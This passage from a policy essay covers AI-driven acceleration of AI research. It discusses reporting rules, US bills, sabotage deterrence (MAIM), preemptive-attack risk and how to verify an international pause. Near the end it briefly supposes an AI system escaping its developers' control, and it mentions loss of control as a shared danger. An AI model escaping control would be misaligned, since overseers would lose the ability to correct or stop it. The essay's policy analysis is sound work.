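Chan and colleagues propose that governments first get better information, through standard reports and perhaps independent auditors based inside AI companies. American nuclear plants already have inspectors on site. The reports would cover what limits research, how much of it AI does, how fast algorithms are improving and how people oversee the systems involved. Some of these figures would help economists estimate whether progress can keep accelerating by itself.

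The second group of proposals concerns the direction and speed of research. Governments could limit how much AI capabilities increase in a given period, require companies to test some systems on isolated networks, or prepare to pause particular work in data centres. They could also fund safety research and neglected medical treatments. Chan and colleagues recommend emergency plans, better defences and faster government decisions to help society adapt.

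Chan's co-authors include Pachocki and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, so people at the companies that would have to file reports support more disclosure. OpenAI has also called for mandatory public tracking of progress towards AI that improves itself. This support makes reporting rules politically easier, but large companies may prefer rules that smaller competitors would struggle to follow.

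By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals on advanced AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Main difference |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | No binding federal safety standards |
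| MONITOR Act | Companies need approval before they release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators work inside companies, and the government can limit how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing the research feedback loop. Requiring approval before release would not by itself stop a company from using a model internally to build the next one. A limit on capability growth would, but the regulator would have to measure that growth. METR's estimates of Anthropic's speed-up varied widely with its statistical assumptions, so a company could easily dispute a finding that it had exceeded the limit. Evaluators would also need to keep getting new tests, since Kinniment and colleagues found that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

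Timing is another weakness. Any bill that the current Congress does not pass by early January must be reintroduced in the next one. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in March 2027, they would start in September 2028, six months after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher.

But politicians can change course within months. The FRONTIER Act, which members of the House introduced in July, aimed in part to set uniform national standards and avoid differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). None of the three proposals now overrides stronger state laws. The executive branch can move even faster. A White House body called the SI Force gave leading AI developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and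 colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's existing approach to approving models. Informal approval is quick, but it protects companies and the public less against favouritism than a law would.

### Preparing before the acceleration

Legislators can save time by agreeing in advance what will happen if AI reaches a certain point. For example, a law could require monthly reports once AI does half of a company's research, and outside approval for larger training runs once the pace of progress doubles.

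Anthropic's threshold is a small test of this idea, with mixed results. The company defined the trigger beforehand and eventually applied it. But METR's estimate was so uncertain that nobody could say with confidence when the pace had doubled. Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" after it met the threshold. Under its policy, the company plans to record all critical AI development and strengthen security. The policy also makes more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic will not commit to following alone. The company can also rewrite its own rules, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated research among the changes since the previous report.

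A trigger written into law would be harder for a company to change than one it set itself. Because the measurements are so uncertain, it would make sense to have early signs trigger light requirements, such as extra reporting, and to save more burdensome ones for stronger evidence. False alarms would then do little harm, and regulators would have better data by the time they had to consider a pause.

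Governments could also use AI to work faster, for example to summarise thousands of consultation responses, compare drafts of a law or look for signs of trouble in companies' reports. AI would save less time on decisions that are slow for political reasons. Negotiators took almost 32 months to agree on the AI Act, mostly because governments and members of parliament wanted different things. Two years passed between the Act's entry into force and enforcement of its rules for general-purpose models. Companies need some of those two years to learn how to comply, although AI might help with that too.

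Other preparations are useful whether or not AI research accelerates. Toner and colleagues recommend stronger defences against cyberattacks and plans for sudden jumps in capability and upheaval in the job market. Even a government that expects steady progress can justify much of this spending, since hospitals already suffer cyberattacks and workers already lose jobs to automation. These measures would help much less if companies lost control of their most capable systems, so governments that take that risk seriously would also need the power to stop a training run.

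## Consequences for international stability

A government can stop a training run in its own country but not easily in a rival's. If a research feedback loop sped up AI progress, a country that was slightly ahead could soon be far ahead, and its rivals might act before that happened. Several things could keep such a lead from being decisive. In public, at least, governments have so far competed over AI mainly through trade restrictions.

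### How a small lead could grow

Suppose two countries make the same progress in AI, but one is always six months behind the other. If progress in both countries becomes ten times as fast, the follower is still six months behind, but the gap between their best systems grows from six months to five years of progress at today's pace.

The gap would take time to reach that size. Chan and colleagues calculate that software progress would become ten times as fast about 17 months after full automation. With a fixed stock of chips, overall progress might then be only five times as fast, and the six-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the earlier pace. The gap would also shrink once progress slowed, because the follower would reach the same point six months later. The leader would therefore have to use its advantage quickly.

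The example assumes that the leader keeps its methods secret. The gap would also threaten others only if better AI became military power that armed forces could use. Chan and colleagues suggest that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. This is plausible there because a cyberweapon is software and needs no factory.

### From fear to attack

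Fear of such a lead could make a government rush. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage argues that fierce competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety. Faster research would make this more tempting. Two months of safety testing uses up a third of a six-month lead at any pace of research, but at ten times today's pace, those two months would bring as much progress as 20 months do now.

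A government that expects a rival to become unbeatable within a year might also attack, because even an attack that brings heavy losses can look better than waiting. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, develops a framework for judging this danger. The version RAND published, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. It also finds that a country is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. One possible reason is that a country with a monopoly would have less to fear from retaliation.

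According to the newsletter Import AI, the study found that an attack is most likely when leaders expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever is first. Leaders' beliefs about AI may therefore matter more than its actual capabilities. If they became convinced that a research loop was under way, an attack could become more likely, even if the loop later stalled.

Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the collection, thinks the greater danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close a rival is. A faster and more transparent race could shorten that period. But speed may make transparency less likely. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative because that evidence could have helped competitors go faster.

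### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and the technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it was finished. The rivals would start with covert interference and could move on to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and eventually attacks on targets unrelated to AI. To make this less dangerous, states would tell one another what would provoke sabotage, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections.

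The main trigger for instability would be fully automated AI research, in which the feedback loop no longer needs people. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that states would be tempted to sabotage such a project anyway, so it is safer to make threats of sabotage predictable.

States would first have to detect the project. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold points out that spies can track chips and data centres much more easily than new algorithms. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with R1, a strong model it had built relatively cheaply. Even METR's staff, who worked inside Anthropic with its help, could not say with confidence when the company's pace had doubled.

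False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. If one large AI project in twenty were a real bid for dominance and spies judged 90% of projects correctly, about two-thirds of their alarms would still be false, because harmless projects would far outnumber real bids.

It is also unclear what level of automation would justify an attack. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that a state could approach full automation in steps too small to justify one. AI's share of Anthropic's research rose quickly during 2026, but there was no obvious moment for a rival to strike.

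Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without an exact line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems willing to test how destructive it would have to be. This argument is fair for extreme acts, which countries can avoid without knowing exactly where the line is. It is less persuasive for automating research, which AI companies do every day and have strong commercial reasons to continue.

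Sabotage might also achieve only a delay. MIRI notes that developers can restore a damaged model from a saved copy. Stuxnet, a cyberweapon used against Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In a small number of tabletop exercises, the American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and both sides continued at a slower pace. Still, a six-month delay would erase a six-month lead, so the side that is behind might consider sabotage well worth the risk.

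The threat could become more dangerous as security improved. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on threatening them with missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the race to superintelligence creates the danger of escalation, with or without their proposal. That is partly true, but a government that openly prepares to strike data centres also gives its rival a reason to strike first.

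The threat of sabotage also wouldn't always be mutual. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American projects, because it can't otherwise compete in AI. A country with no leading project of its own has little to lose if others retaliate with sabotage.

### Why a lead might not be decisive

Followers can copy. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that does some research of its own and also closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month by learning from the leader. If the speeds stay constant, the gap settles at

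(leader's speed − speed of the follower's own research) / share of the gap closed by copying each month

In Gan's illustrative figures, copying closes 10.6% of the gap each month, and the follower's own research is about 13% as fast as the leader's. The gap then settles at about eight months of the leader's progress. If research in both countries became ten times as fast but copying didn't speed up, the gap would settle at almost seven years of progress at the original speed. Copying at today's rate therefore wouldn't stop a small lead from growing.

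Copying could speed up too, because AI can help with it and theft can transfer years of work at once. Lifland and colleagues think that if American companies trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. But China would still need enough chips to run many copies.

The weak-link argument also applies to armed forces. An AI system might design a better missile interceptor in a day, but people would still have to test it, build hundreds and train crews to use them. Rivals could watch the tests and prepare a response. These delays give little protection against cyberattacks, which an agency could launch without re-equipping an army.

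In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to end the protection that nuclear weapons give. An attacker would have to destroy nearly all of a rival's weapons at once, with a plan it could never test in realistic conditions. If the rival had 100 weapons and the attack had an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, there would still be a 63% chance that at least one survived. A cyberattack on the systems that control all the weapons could avoid this problem, but the defender can disconnect those systems from outside networks, use decoys and keep other ways to deliver a weapon. Fearon worries more that AGI could help small groups make weapons of mass destruction.

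Some advances would favour the defender. AI that finds and repairs software flaws, for example, could make a surprise cyberattack less likely to succeed. But a defensive technology doesn't always make war less likely. A nearly perfect missile shield would let its owner attack without fear of retaliation, so rivals might want to act before it was ready.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces. The strategy doesn't depend on winning the race to AGI or slowing it down, which is an advantage when forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ by decades.

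### What the evidence is worth

Most of the evidence is theoretical. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), cooperation produces the most growth, but mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome of the game. Adding shared dangers to the game, such as loss of control, can make cooperation possible. The result therefore depends on how much the players gain from winning and lose from a disaster, and nobody can measure either.

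War games use real people, but the organisers choose the situation. One of RAND's "Day After AGI" scenarios, for example, has AI in control of robots, drones, power and water supplies. Such exercises can expose gaps in a government's plans, but they can't show how likely the situation is. Players who know the game is about superintelligence may also take it more seriously than a president would.

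There are few close historical parallels. The United States had the only nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to keep its monopoly. It has since attacked Iran's nuclear programme, and Hendrycks and Khoja give this attack as a parallel to MAIM. But China, unlike Iran, could retaliate with nuclear weapons, so the case is weak evidence about whether the United States would attack Chinese data centres.

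Governments' recent actions are a better guide to what they currently believe. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has changed the rules several times since. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes American controls and China's response as reinforcing each other, and warns that China could seek leverage in places such as the Taiwan Strait.

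China has responded with controls of its own. In August 2023 it began requiring licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in making some chips. In December 2024 it banned their export to the United States but suspended the ban in November 2025, so the two governments can also ease tensions.

The American restrictions have not produced a wide gap between American and Chinese public models. Hendrycks and Khoja cite a 2025 judgement that the two countries were probably only months apart. This fits the estimate that open models are about four months behind closed ones, since leading Chinese companies release many of their models openly. China might be closer still without the chip controls, and American companies' unreleased models could be further ahead.

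In 2025 MIRI asked why governments weren't already going beyond export controls and using threats or sabotage to stop AI progress. Perhaps leaders did not expect a decisive advantage soon, or perhaps some sabotage had stayed secret. Most of this government behavior came before METR's assessment of Anthropic, so it may not show how governments would act if they came to believe that AI research was in a fast feedback loop.

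### Could an agreement keep up?

Gan describes the AI Futures Project's "Plan A", in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race. They pause in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040. Each country declares its chips, and training takes place only in data centres that inspectors have audited. The group's newer forecasts leave much less time, with Lifland and colleagues now expecting a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They want an industry-wide pause first, then an international agreement.

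To see when such a pause would hold, Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that secretly breaks the pause gets 3.2 if its rival finds out too late, and 1 if its rival finds out in time to respond. With these payoffs, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches 32%. At that threshold, about two in three attempts to cheat would still succeed, which might be too many for a government that thought its survival was at stake.

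Cheating also has to be detected sooner as the pause goes on. Countries keep adding chips, so a follower that cheats could catch up with the frozen leader in 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. Faster detection costs more, and eventually the cost exceeds the value of the agreement.

| Terms of the pause | How long cooperation can last in Gan's example |
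|---|---|
| Basic terms | 19 months |
| Both countries also do verified safety research | 25 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 32 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't start |

Gan chose these numbers for illustration, but all the durations are well short of Plan A's five years. A limit on new chips would help, because growth in the chip supply shortens the time available.

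Better algorithms would cause a similar problem even with a fixed number of chips. Suppose it takes 100,000 chips to train a model at the level where the countries paused. If algorithmic efficiency kept tripling each year, about 400 would be enough after five years. Inspectors could hardly miss a project with 100,000 chips, but 400 would fit in an ordinary building. A real pause in research would slow algorithmic progress, so inspectors would have to check research as well as large training runs. Research is much harder to check, because the same chips can serve customers or run automated researchers.

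*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses limits on training compute as a proxy for danger, because the science of AI safety is too undeveloped to support a more direct rule. These limits would have to fall as algorithms improved. The report adds that an agreement may be unnecessary if the United States can keep its lead through chip controls and very strong security. That lead is hard to count on if China could probably steal the most important methods.

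Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, also see a political obstacle, because civilian and military AI are so similar that inspectors would need access to both commercial and military secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a "cartel" to make military systems recognisably different from civilian ones. This could make some weapons easier to monitor, but it wouldn't reveal a research loop inside a civilian company. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject arms control for AI altogether. They stress how much AI could increase a state's power, which would also tempt each side to cheat.

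Countries could start with smaller steps than a pause. Chan and colleagues recommend that they share information about incidents, agree on which warning signs to report, fund research into verification and run war games. If an AI system escaped its developers' control, for example, telling a rival country could keep it from mistaking the accident for an attack. These steps wouldn't stop a determined government from racing, but they require far less trust than a pause, and countries could begin them before anyone knows whether the acceleration will continue.
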